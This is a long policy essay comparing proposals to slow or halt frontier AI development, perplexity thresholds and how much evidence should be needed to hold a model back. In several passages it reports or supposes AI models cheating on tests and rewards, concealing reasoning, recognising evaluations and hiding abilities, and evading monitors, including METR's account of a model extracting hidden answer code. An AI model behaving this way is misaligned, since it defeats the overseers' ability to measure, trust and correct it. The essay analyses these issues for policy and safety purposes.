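Altman and Brockman of OpenAI published their proposal a few hours after Amodei's. Their first principle, the limit relative to people, would apply even to a perfectly aligned AI, because something vastly beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. As written, this is stricter than Amodei's principle, which would let a developer continue once its safeguards had caught up.

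The limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques grows and "as human capabilities grow". It is unclear whether the second condition includes what people can do with AI's help. A doctor who works with Heron may find tumours she would miss alone. If that counts as growth in human capability, every better model raises the limit on the next one, and the limit restrains very little. If only unaided ability counts, the limit would hardly move. In a post reproduced by NDTV Profit, Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. He expects monitoring and alignment to hold back progress in the near term, and he expects the question of how much smarter than people AI should be to come later.

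The second principle, proof of adequate safeguards at each capability threshold, is the practical part. It builds on OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay of 22 November by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He asks for an industry standard that specifies a first limit on development and what developers must achieve before they go past it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and look for signs of misconduct. These monitors work only as long as the written reasoning reflects what the model is actually doing.

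OpenAI has not published a test of monitorability for the first threshold, but one might look like this. Calder stages 100 tasks in which it has trained Heron to copy patient records in secret, and its monitor catches 92. When Calder repeats the test with Heron's successor, the monitor catches 60. If the standard required it to catch 90, Calder could not build anything more capable than the successor until it had a better monitor.

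Monitorability makes sense as a first test, because Calder cannot correct behaviour it cannot see. But it covers only part of the danger. A monitor might show Calder exactly how Heron was helping a criminal attack a hospital, and Calder might still be too slow to stop him. Pachocki also expects models to become more aware of when people are evaluating them, and a model that recognises a staged task may behave better than it would in a real one.

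Pachocki's reason for urgency differs a little from Amodei's. He worries about research by AI into better methods of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. He thinks the usual fear of development without human oversight misses this risk. OpenAI's models went suddenly from struggling with open mathematical problems to solving one after another, and he thinks a similar rush of discoveries about pretraining could come as soon as 2027, perhaps while people are still in charge. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough. Amodei's waiting period would partly cover this case because it also restricts research that people supervise, but the restriction would last only for each model's first few months.

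### How perplexity works

Both Pachocki and OpenAI's leaders want to base the thresholds partly on perplexity. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. To measure perplexity, a developer shows the model text that it did not train on and records the probability it gave to each token that actually followed. If those probabilities are p1, p2 and so on up to pN, then

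perplexity = (p1 × p2 × … × pN)^(−1/N)

Suppose a text begins "The surgeon replaced the" and a model gives the next four words, "patient's damaged heart valve", probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.625 and 0.8, with each word counted as one token. The product of these probabilities is 0.0625, or 1/16, and its fourth root is 1/2, so the perplexity is 2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely words. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, for a model that predicts every token with certainty, but no model can reach it on real text because most sentences could continue in several natural ways, as HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱* (2026) explains.

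OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, which happens to fall within the range where Pachocki expects the next big change. The table converts his figures on the assumption that he uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
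| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Results on open problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further "transformative capabilities", which he cannot name |

The score fell only from 2.7 to 2.1 between the first ChatGPT and models that can do original mathematics, so small differences evidently matter. Some uncertainty in any text is impossible to remove, though nobody knows how much. As models approach that floor, Pachocki expects smaller reductions in the score to bring larger gains in ability.

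### Whether perplexity tracks dangerous ability

Perplexity should have some connection to a model's abilities, because a model has to represent something about how a network break-in works to predict the next line of a program that carries one out. Perplexity should therefore reflect a broad improvement even when nobody has written a test for the abilities that come with it. Tests of particular abilities cannot do this, and developers have to replace them when they become too easy for newer models. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure for limits under many kinds of pacing.

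But the score misses gains made after pretraining, which can be very large. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from models that reason step by step. If governments had set a limit just below GPT-4's score in 2023, it would have allowed almost all of that progress.

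An average score can also hide a large improvement in a dangerous subject. Suppose one token in 10,000 of the test text concerns lethal viruses, and a new model predicts those tokens far better, so that its average log score on them falls from 3 to 1. That lowers the overall score by 2/10,000, or 0.0002. The fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about 0.08, four hundred times as large. OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, which presumably contains very little virology, so they could not reveal such a change.

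Comparing models from different companies is harder still. Mint's *Explained* notes that perplexity can help compare models on the same data if they split it into tokens in the same way. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte file equally well, each with a total log score of 200. The first splits the file into 250 tokens and gets a log-perplexity of 0.8, while the second splits it into 200 and gets 1.0. A rule that stopped models scoring below 0.9 would stop the first and allow the second. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggests that companies may need to report bits per byte instead. This measure converts the total to bits and divides it by the file's length in bytes, which gives about 0.29 for both models.

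Microsoft avoided the problem because it splits text the same way OpenAI does, and OpenAI let it use the same test data. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, which Suleyman said was close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the first sign that two laboratories can produce comparable numbers, though few rivals will have access to each other's private code.

A limit would also give developers, who normally try to lower their models' perplexity, a reason to keep the score just high enough to be permitted. A company could do this by leaving text similar to the test data out of training, while the model improved at everything else. An outside body would therefore need held-out test data, as in Hassabis's plan.

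For these reasons, perplexity seems more useful as a sign that a model needs close examination than as a test of whether development may continue. OpenAI's leaders propose using it alongside other evaluations, but they have not said which ones, or which would take priority if the results conflicted.

### What the proposals leave blank

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) judged Amodei's plan more detailed than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. That assessment is fair, particularly on what a government would do.

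| | Amodei | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What slows development | A wait before a new model helps to build the next; thresholds that require matching safeguards | Limits relative to people; thresholds that require proof of safeguards |
| How to measure ability | Left to an agency | Perplexity, with other evaluations |
| Who sets the rules | A public agency, under federal law | Developers, through shared standards |
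| If the safeguards are good enough | Development continues | Development continues, up to a limit relative to people |
| Numbers | 60 to 90 days for the first wait | None for any limit |

Neither company has named a capability level at which a developer must stop. Amodei proposes no values for his thresholds, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. His figures do suggest that if unknown abilities are likely to appear at a score of about 0.70, a cautious limit would be somewhat above that. An OpenAI model had already reached about 0.76, and the remaining distance is smaller than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Until somebody proposes a number, each company can support a limit while assuming that it will not apply to its next model.

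An agency could combine the measures by using perplexity to decide which models need closer tests. Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common yardstick, according to Diario TI. But Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic, which prefers tests of particular capabilities, has not named a concrete alternative. He wants Anthropic and Google to publish their scores too, though he accepts that securities law may keep Anthropic quiet until 14 December, following its stock market listing.

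Other companies have supported the measuring more than the limit. Suleyman said that Microsoft fully supported OpenAI's transparency and would share its own pretraining progress on a common test set. He called this a step towards coordination on pacing, but did not name a score at which Microsoft would stop. Hassabis had backed Amodei's call in September. PYMNTS cites Google DeepMind researchers who caution that low perplexity does not prove a model is accurate, but this technical point about the measure does not commit the company to anything.

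There is also no enforcer yet. Amodei wants a public agency to make the final decision, but no agency has that power now, and CAISI would need Congress to grant it. OpenAI's standards would depend on companies keeping an agreement among themselves, and Meta has already rejected a coordinated slowdown. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and an agreement that nobody checks would not solve that problem.

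Neither plan has a timetable, although Amodei and Pachocki, who both worry about self-improvement, have given dates for the danger. Amodei's six to twelve months run from September 2026, and Pachocki's rush of discoveries could begin in 2027. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. Amodei, quoted by The Indian Express, proposes that companies set voluntary standards until the law is ready. His plan would then depend on voluntary cooperation, as OpenAI's does, during the months he considers most dangerous.

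## The case for stopping development, and why the companies reject it

Advocates of a halt doubt that slowing down is enough, because a company that slows down will still build a dangerous model if its safety research fails. They want development to stop and to resume only when somebody has shown that it is safe.

### The six-month pause of 2023

The best-known request for a halt is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. It appeared eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and more than 31,000 people have signed it. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories did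 not act quickly.

The signatories argued that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including their creators, could understand, predict or reliably control. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in a criminal trial. Meanwhile, developers could keep making existing models more accurate and reliable.

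These demands are hard to reconcile, because six months is very little time to meet such a high standard of proof. The signatories did not say whether the pause would continue if the protocols were not ready, and Fortune (2023) noted that they did not explain how anyone would verify it. Musk signed, but Altman and Amodei did not, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. No leading laboratory paused development. AI ethics researchers, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, objected that the letter neglected existing misuse of AI.

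Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought a six-month pause was better than nothing but refused to sign the letter because it asked for too little. In TIME, he argued that the danger comes after AI becomes smarter than people. He also argued that nobody can calculate in advance where the critical thresholds are, so a laboratory might cross one without noticing. If he is right, a halt has to begin well before the dangerous level and last until researchers understand much more than they do now.

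### A ban with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. The institute has since counted more than 134,000 signatures. The signatories include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and political figures from the left and the right. The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

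Lifting the ban would require the public's consent as well as scientific consensus on the evidence. Even if every scientist thought a superintelligence would be safe, it would remain illegal if the public did not want it. Altman partly accepts the need for public consent, since he says society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

Neither condition comes with a way to judge whether it has been met. Suppose Calder wants to build a superintelligent successor to Heron, and 100 specialists review the plan. If 70 think Calder could control the result and 30 do not, Calder might call that a broad consensus, but the 30 would presumably disagree. A law would have to define how to judge each condition, although a short public statement can leave this open.

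The signatories mean AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Sanders and Casar's bill sets a much lower threshold and would cover AI that merely matches people. Under the signatories' definition, Heron, which works about as well as a competent professional, would stay legal. But Calder cannot know for certain before a training run whether the next model will meet that definition, so a working ban has to stop some training runs that would have turned out harmless.

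### A treaty to enforce it

Treaty drafters have tried to fill in these details. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows principles from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. A longer design by MIRI researchers, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the scale of AI training and, because they would not trust one another, verify each other's compliance. People could keep using today's safe applications.

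The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. If one of Calder's engineers discovered how to train Heron with a tenth of the computation, telling anyone might be a crime. This is a severe restriction on science, but without it more efficient methods would gradually make the cap ineffective.

The halt would last, possibly for decades, until development could proceed without the dangers that MIRI fears. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

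### Employees and plaintiffs

In November 2026, Axios reported that some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to stop training new models. The report drew on more than two dozen people who knew about the companies' internal discussions. The employees worried that models learn to cheat on the tests that earn them rewards, and that the most advanced ones hide their reasoning or give misleading explanations of it. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes one researcher as saying that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, some of the employees thought these problems could still be fixed, while others wanted training to end.

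These employees' concern is more credible because they see internal models that outsiders cannot, and because many presumably own shares that a halt would make less valuable. But they spoke anonymously, and it is unclear how many want training to stop. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back releases even at a cost. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic is right about internal models, but its point also supports the employees' case, because the only sure way to avoid the danger from an internal model is not to train it.

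On 12 November, four non-profit groups asked a San Francisco court to order a halt. The Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, which makes Musk's Grok models. They cite incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, as well as the companies' own warnings. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, the warnings include Amodei's suggestion in 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of a disastrous outcome.

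The plaintiffs argue that the companies are breaking California's law against unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Phil Aroneanu of the Irreplaceable Education Fund wants a freeze until the technology is "under control" and Americans have a say in its future, as quoted in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. These are roughly the superintelligence statement's two conditions. The court has not ordered anything yet, and the plaintiffs are not trying to shut down existing chatbots, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. If they win, the order will bind five American companies but none of their foreign competitors.

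### Three reasons against a halt

In his November essay, Amodei gives three reasons for thinking a halt "both infeasible and undesirable": authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it is possible to build it safely. OpenAI similarly wrote in 2023, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, that stopping the development of artificial general intelligence forever was neither possible nor desirable. Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare* reports that OpenAI's founders added that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. Few advocates want a permanent halt, but a treaty like MIRI's would need extensive surveillance even if it were temporary.

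Competition from authoritarian states is a good reason for America not to stop alone for long. If Calder halts and a Chinese laboratory continues, the Chinese laboratory will catch up and may overtake it. But according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026), Amodei thinks American companies can slow down as far as their lead allows. By the same reasoning, they could stop completely, as long as the halt was shorter than their lead.

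If an agreement also stopped development in China, neither side would gain an advantage unless it cheated. Amodei could still object that cheating would be tempting, because a secret project would get further ahead when everyone else had stopped. That objection is about verification, and it is weaker than an objection to any halt.

The claim that a halt is infeasible is better supported. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected even a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's state-run Global Times described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. A proposal to stop would probably meet more opposition. Amodei still argues for coordination with China, however, so he evidently thinks a proposal can be worth making even if governments reject it at first. What governments consider feasible also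 depends partly on what the leading companies ask for.

**Lost benefits.** Amodei has a personal reason to worry about delay. In September, he wrote that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Delay would lead to more deaths, and the number would depend mostly on how long it lasted.

Suppose better AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year. Delaying it by two years would then lose 20 million lives. If the halt also reduced the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people, it would save more lives than it lost once it cut that risk by more than 0.25 percentage points (20 million divided by 8 billion). A fifty-year halt would lose 500 million lives and would have to cut the risk by more than 6.25 points. These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out everyone not yet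 born. Amodei's 25 per cent may not have referred to a catastrophe of this size, but if it did, a two-year halt that removed more than a hundredth of the risk would be worthwhile.

The benefits argument is therefore strong against a very long halt and fairly weak against a short one. It also doesn't explain why Amodei prefers pacing to a pause. He hopes slowing down will delay critical levels of capability by a year or two, and a patient who needs a new drug loses about as much from that delay as from a pause of the same length.

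The belief that AI can be built safely matters most, because if it is wrong, the benefits may never arrive and it will hardly matter which country builds the AI. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, such as how carefully they train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. That is a good argument that care reduces the risk, but not that it will reduce it enough. In thezvi, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why the company would find out in time if it couldn't.

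In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of its models going off the rails from "very low" to "low", The Indian Express reported. Even if Amodei is right that safe AI is possible, it may not be possible yet. If researchers need three more years to learn how to control a superintelligence, that is a reason to wait three years.

### What would make them stop

Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. OpenAI says it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make this commitment. In 2023, OpenAI emphasised that the benefits were too great to give up forever, but it now accepts that they might have to be given up if the alternative is losing control.

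Neither company says what evidence would change its mind or who would decide. Outsiders also can't easily check what a company believes, and a company with billions invested in its next model has a strong incentive not to change its mind. Calder could more usefully promise to stop training if Heron fooled its monitor in more than five out of 100 staged tests, as counted by an embedded evaluator. OpenAI's commitment to halt development of a "Critical" model until it has specified safeguards is closer to this, but the company still judges its own results.

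The companies have shown that they can stop for a short time. VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September and that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. Both intended to resume, so these decisions are little evidence of what would make them stop for good.

### Would they support a pause that bound everyone?

Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties, a question from Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten. If Amodei said yes, his main objection to a pause would be that rivals might not stop. If he said no, he would want to continue even if China stopped, either for the benefits or because he trusts Anthropic to build AI safely. Amodei did not answer the question in his November essay, and Mowshowitz presumes he would say no.

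Hassabis has come closest to endorsing a pause. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate one, to let regulation and society catch up, if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing. He replied, "I think so." *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from Robert Wright's newsletter. His answer is consistent with his earlier view, since he had refused to sign the 2023 letter partly because only the signatories would have stopped. But he had also warned that chips would keep improving during a long moratorium, so many more people could build a dangerous model afterwards. A universal pause on training would not remove that problem unless it covered chips too. He was answering a hypothetical question about companies, and he did not commit Google DeepMind to anything.

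Altman has not said directly whether he would support a universal pause. OpenAI wants limits on superintelligence that would also bind its rivals, but development would continue up to each limit. When Trump rejected a slowdown, Altman suggested that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize, according to Alberto. This implies that Altman would welcome an international deal, though not necessarily one that stops development. Musk signed the 2023 letter, which asked for a pause that included all key actors, and launched his own AI company the same year. Zuckerberg rejects even a coordinated slowdown, so he would presumably oppose a universal pause.

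People who want a global pause disagree about what a company should do without one. Alexander argues against demanding that careful companies stop alone, because if the race continues, less careful companies will build the models that matter. Mowshowitz replies in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone who helps to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

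Irving (2026) takes a middle position in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. He proposes that one company stop training frontier models on its own terms, move the staff to safety research and products, and resume if no other company follows. If Calder did this for three months and its rivals carried on, it would lose at most about three months of progress. Irving doubts that it is easier to get companies to promise to pause if others pause, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals. His own plan has some of the same difficulty, since Calder would have to decide whether a rival's vague promise to be careful counted as following.

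### When a conditional halt becomes a ban

Unlike a blanket ban, which lasts until legislators repeal it, a conditional halt ends when its conditions are met. In Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary supporter suggests that America and China agree in advance on "red lines" that would start a pause and "green lines" that would end it. The green lines would describe the methods of control both governments wanted to see before development resumed. Companies could then direct their research towards meeting those conditions, which they cannot do under a ban.

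How much an order to stop development helps depends on its conditions. Hindustan Times reports that in September Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that in October eight states asked courts to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. OpenAI could meet Florida's condition fairly quickly by accepting an overseer, but no developer knows how to meet the eight states' condition, so for now it would work as a ban on self-improving models. The condition is even harder to meet if a model can hide its intentions, because good behaviour in tests is then weak evidence that it is aligned.

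A halt can also last indefinitely if it prevents the research needed to end it. Amodei dismissed the 2023 pause because he thought the models of that time were too weak to be worth studying. But he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so researchers would have plenty to work on if training stopped in 2026, and his reasoning now supports a pause.

The companies' own proposals could have the same effect as a halt, since frontier training in America would stop if no leading developer's safeguards met Amodei's thresholds. He differs from advocates of a halt mainly over what should happen while the evidence is unclear. If nobody can tell whether Calder could control Heron's successor, MIRI would forbid the training run, while Amodei would probably allow it unless regulators found the risk unacceptable. OpenAI's thresholds would require Calder to demonstrate its safeguards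 before going further, so OpenAI is closer to MIRI than to Anthropic on this point.

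## How much evidence should be needed before a model is held back

Someone has to decide whether Calder may build Heron's successor, even if nobody can tell whether Calder could control it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI models improve quickly, but evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, but it makes no policy recommendations and does not set a threshold for how much evidence is enough.

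If Calder releases a dangerous Heron, the people it harms can usually tell that something went wrong, but a hospital that would have used a safe Heron to repair its network may never learn what it missed if an official holds the model back. This gives officials a reason to be too cautious. Companies lose sales while they wait, so they have a reason to be too bold.

### Whether a demand for evidence causes delay

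In 2024 the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". By July 2025, Bommasani and a larger group were mainly asking governments to help produce that evidence. They wanted developers to test models before release and tell the public more about their safety practices. They also wanted legal protection for outside researchers and better monitoring of harm after release.

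They recommended focusing on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Heron broke into the copy of the hospital network in one attempt in five. That adds little if a criminal with ordinary software already succeeds one time in six, but a great deal if he succeeds one time in a hundred.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) answer the 2024 article in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agree that policymakers need evidence, but argue that too high a standard can stop people from gathering it. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also know more about harms that are easy to measure or have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986. Even if each flight had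 carried a 28 per cent chance of disaster, the shuttle would have had about a one in 20 chance of completing all nine, so its record was weak evidence of safety.

They also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. They quote similar language from the AI debate, including that of a partner at Andreessen Horowitz who wanted new rules only "once we understand the marginal risks". The 2024 article had seventeen authors, and it did not disclose the company ties of five of them, including a vice president at Meta. But a call for evidence can be right even if it suits the person making it. Bommasani's group gave the same tobacco and fossil fuel examples in 2025, and by then disclosed several of its members' ties.

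The most useful part of Casper and colleagues' argument is their distinction between process rules, which govern how developers work, and substantive rules, which limit what they may do. In food regulation, requiring a nutrition label is a process rule and banning an ingredient is a substantive one. Ignorance about a risk can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing information. The process rules Casper and colleagues suggest include registration, independent risk assessments and incident reports.

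This is a good answer to anyone who opposes a law like California's SB 53 for lack of evidence. It is less useful for deciding whether to require approval before release, which combines the two kinds of rule. A duty to have Heron tested is a process rule, but if Calder cannot sell Heron until the tester finishes, the duty also delays sales as a temporary ban would. Both groups would have Calder test Heron and publish the results, but neither specifies how bad the results must be to stop the release.

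### What a test result is worth

Suppose that 2 per cent of models like Heron are dangerous. A test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. If developers submitted 10,000 such models, the results would look like this:

| Result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance that a model with this result is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 160 ÷ 1,140, or about 14% |
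| Cleared | 40 | 8,820 | 40 ÷ 8,860, or about 0.45% |

An official who held back every flagged model would be wrong about six times out of seven, because safe models are so much more common. That could still be the right policy. If holding a model back prevents the harm entirely, it is worthwhile when

chance of danger × harm > cost of delay

Holding back a flagged model is justified only if the harm it could cause is more than about 7 times the loss from delay (1 ÷ 0.14). For a cleared model, the harm has to be more than about 220 times the loss (1 ÷ 0.0045), and without any test it would have to be more than 50 times.

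Suppose a three-month delay to Heron costs Calder and its customers a total of $300 million. If the test flags Heron, holding it back makes sense when a dangerous model would do more than about $2.1 billion of damage. If the test clears it, that threshold rises to about $66 billion. So if the worst Heron could do is a $1 billion attack, Calder should release it even if the test flags it. If Heron could help somebody start a pandemic that costs $1 trillion, Calder should hold it back even if it passes. The test result should affect the decision only when the possible damage falls between the two thresholds, as with a $50 billion cyberattack. This helps explain why test results do little to sway people who fear a catastrophe or people who expect only ordinary accidents.

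Standards of proof borrowed from the courts work badly here. In most civil cases, a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than false. If an official had to meet that standard to show that Heron was dangerous, Calder could release a flagged Heron, because the chance of danger is only 14 per cent. The expected damage would be about $7 billion (14 per cent of $50 billion), while delay would cost $300 million. The 2023 open letter instead called for safety "beyond a reasonable doubt". If that means less than a 0.1 per cent chance of danger, even a cleared Heron would fail, however small the potential harm.

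A sensible law would also require little evidence for a short delay and more for a long one. A three-week delay costs less than a quarter as much as a three-month one, and the time could be used for a second test. If the second test were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, a Heron that failed both would have about a 57 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it failed the first but passed the second, the chance would be about 3.5 per cent.

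### Which assumptions divide people

All the numbers above are invented, and changing one of them can reverse the decision. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Flagged model: harm must exceed the cost of delay by | Cleared model: harm must exceed the cost of delay by |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 7 times | 220 times |
| Only 0.1% of models are dangerous | 126 times | 4,500 times |
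| 20% of models are dangerous | 1.5 times | 19 times |
| The test catches only 20% of dangerous models | 26 times | 56 times |
| Holding a model back prevents only a quarter of the harm | 29 times | 890 times |

The share of models that are dangerous affects the decision most, and it is also the number people know least about. If Huang is right that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero, no test result could justify a delay because of that danger. If Yudkowsky is right that a laboratory could cross a fatal threshold without noticing, passing a test provides little reassurance. The two could therefore agree about every test Heron took and still disagree about whether to hold it back.

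Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, researchers at Princeton, reject such estimates for artificial general intelligence. In a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, they write, "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." They are right that nobody can count past catastrophes of this kind, but an official who refuses to choose a number still makes an implicit judgement about the risk. If a $300 million delay would prevent a possible $50 billion attack, releasing Heron makes sense only if the chance of danger is below 0.6 per cent.

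Open-weight developers dispute the last row, because holding Heron back prevents little harm if a similar model is already available. People who expect great medical benefits from AI see more harm in delay. Neither group has to claim that Heron is safe, so better safety tests would not settle their disagreement with people who want it held back.

Researchers can study the fourth row directly, unlike the others. When a test misses most dangerous models, a flag is less alarming and a pass is less reassuring, so a model's estimated risk can be almost the same after either result.

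### How good the tests are

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes successfully half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

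| How METR counts the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| It leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these measurements robust. If a law set stricter duties at 50 hours, whether they applied to GPT-5.6 Sol would depend on the scoring method. It is not obvious which method a regulator should use. Cheating on an accounting task does not show that a model can do accounting, but breaking into the system that marks its work may show the ability a security test is meant to detect.

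METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It relied partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That is a reasonable expert judgement, but a company could easily contest such a judgement in court if a regulator used it to block a release.

The tests also have too few difficult tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. Only five are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. If a model solved three of those five, its true success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be from about 15 to 95 per cent. The tests are therefore least reliable for the most capable models, to which thresholds are supposed to apply.

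Another problem is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Suppose Heron recognises three out of four tests and hides its ability in those tests. A test that would otherwise catch 80 per cent of dangerous models would then catch only 20 per cent of models like Heron (fourth row of the table above).

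METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but was somewhat reassured that the model did so openly enough for people to notice. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because they could have learned to avoid detection. It thinks ordinary pre-release testing cannot rule this out, and that evaluators need deep access to a developer's internal systems. This is a strong argument for embedded evaluators, but it also means that a regulator who sees only the finished model may not be able to tell whether it passed because it behaves well or because it hid its misbehaviour.

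As a condition of METR's access, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post, although METR says their review did not alter its conclusions. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Test conditions can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is in use. Testers often remove the filters that customers would face, which makes the model look more dangerous. But customers may run it for longer and with more tools than testers do, or combine many copies. Calder's figure of one in five is for a single copy of Heron working alone, and a thousand copies sharing what they learn could do much better.

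### What Claude Mythos Preview showed

The companies responded more to Anthropic's claims about what Claude Mythos Preview could do to critical software than they had to any time horizon. Evidence from working attacks avoids some of the problems with test scores. An attack on a program either works or it doesn't, and the program's maintainers can repeat it. One confirmed attack shows that a model has the ability, but even a hundred failed attempts can't show that it lacks the ability, because a model may hide what it can do.

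The results were much weaker evidence of how much damage a release would cause. Finding a flaw in a program is only part of attacking a hospital, whose staff may notice the intruder or have backups. Anthropic also chose what to publish, and it benefits commercially from a reputation for having an exceptionally powerful model. METR separately estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which supports the claim that Mythos was unusually capable. But the estimate covers software tasks in general, and METR considers measurements in that range unstable.

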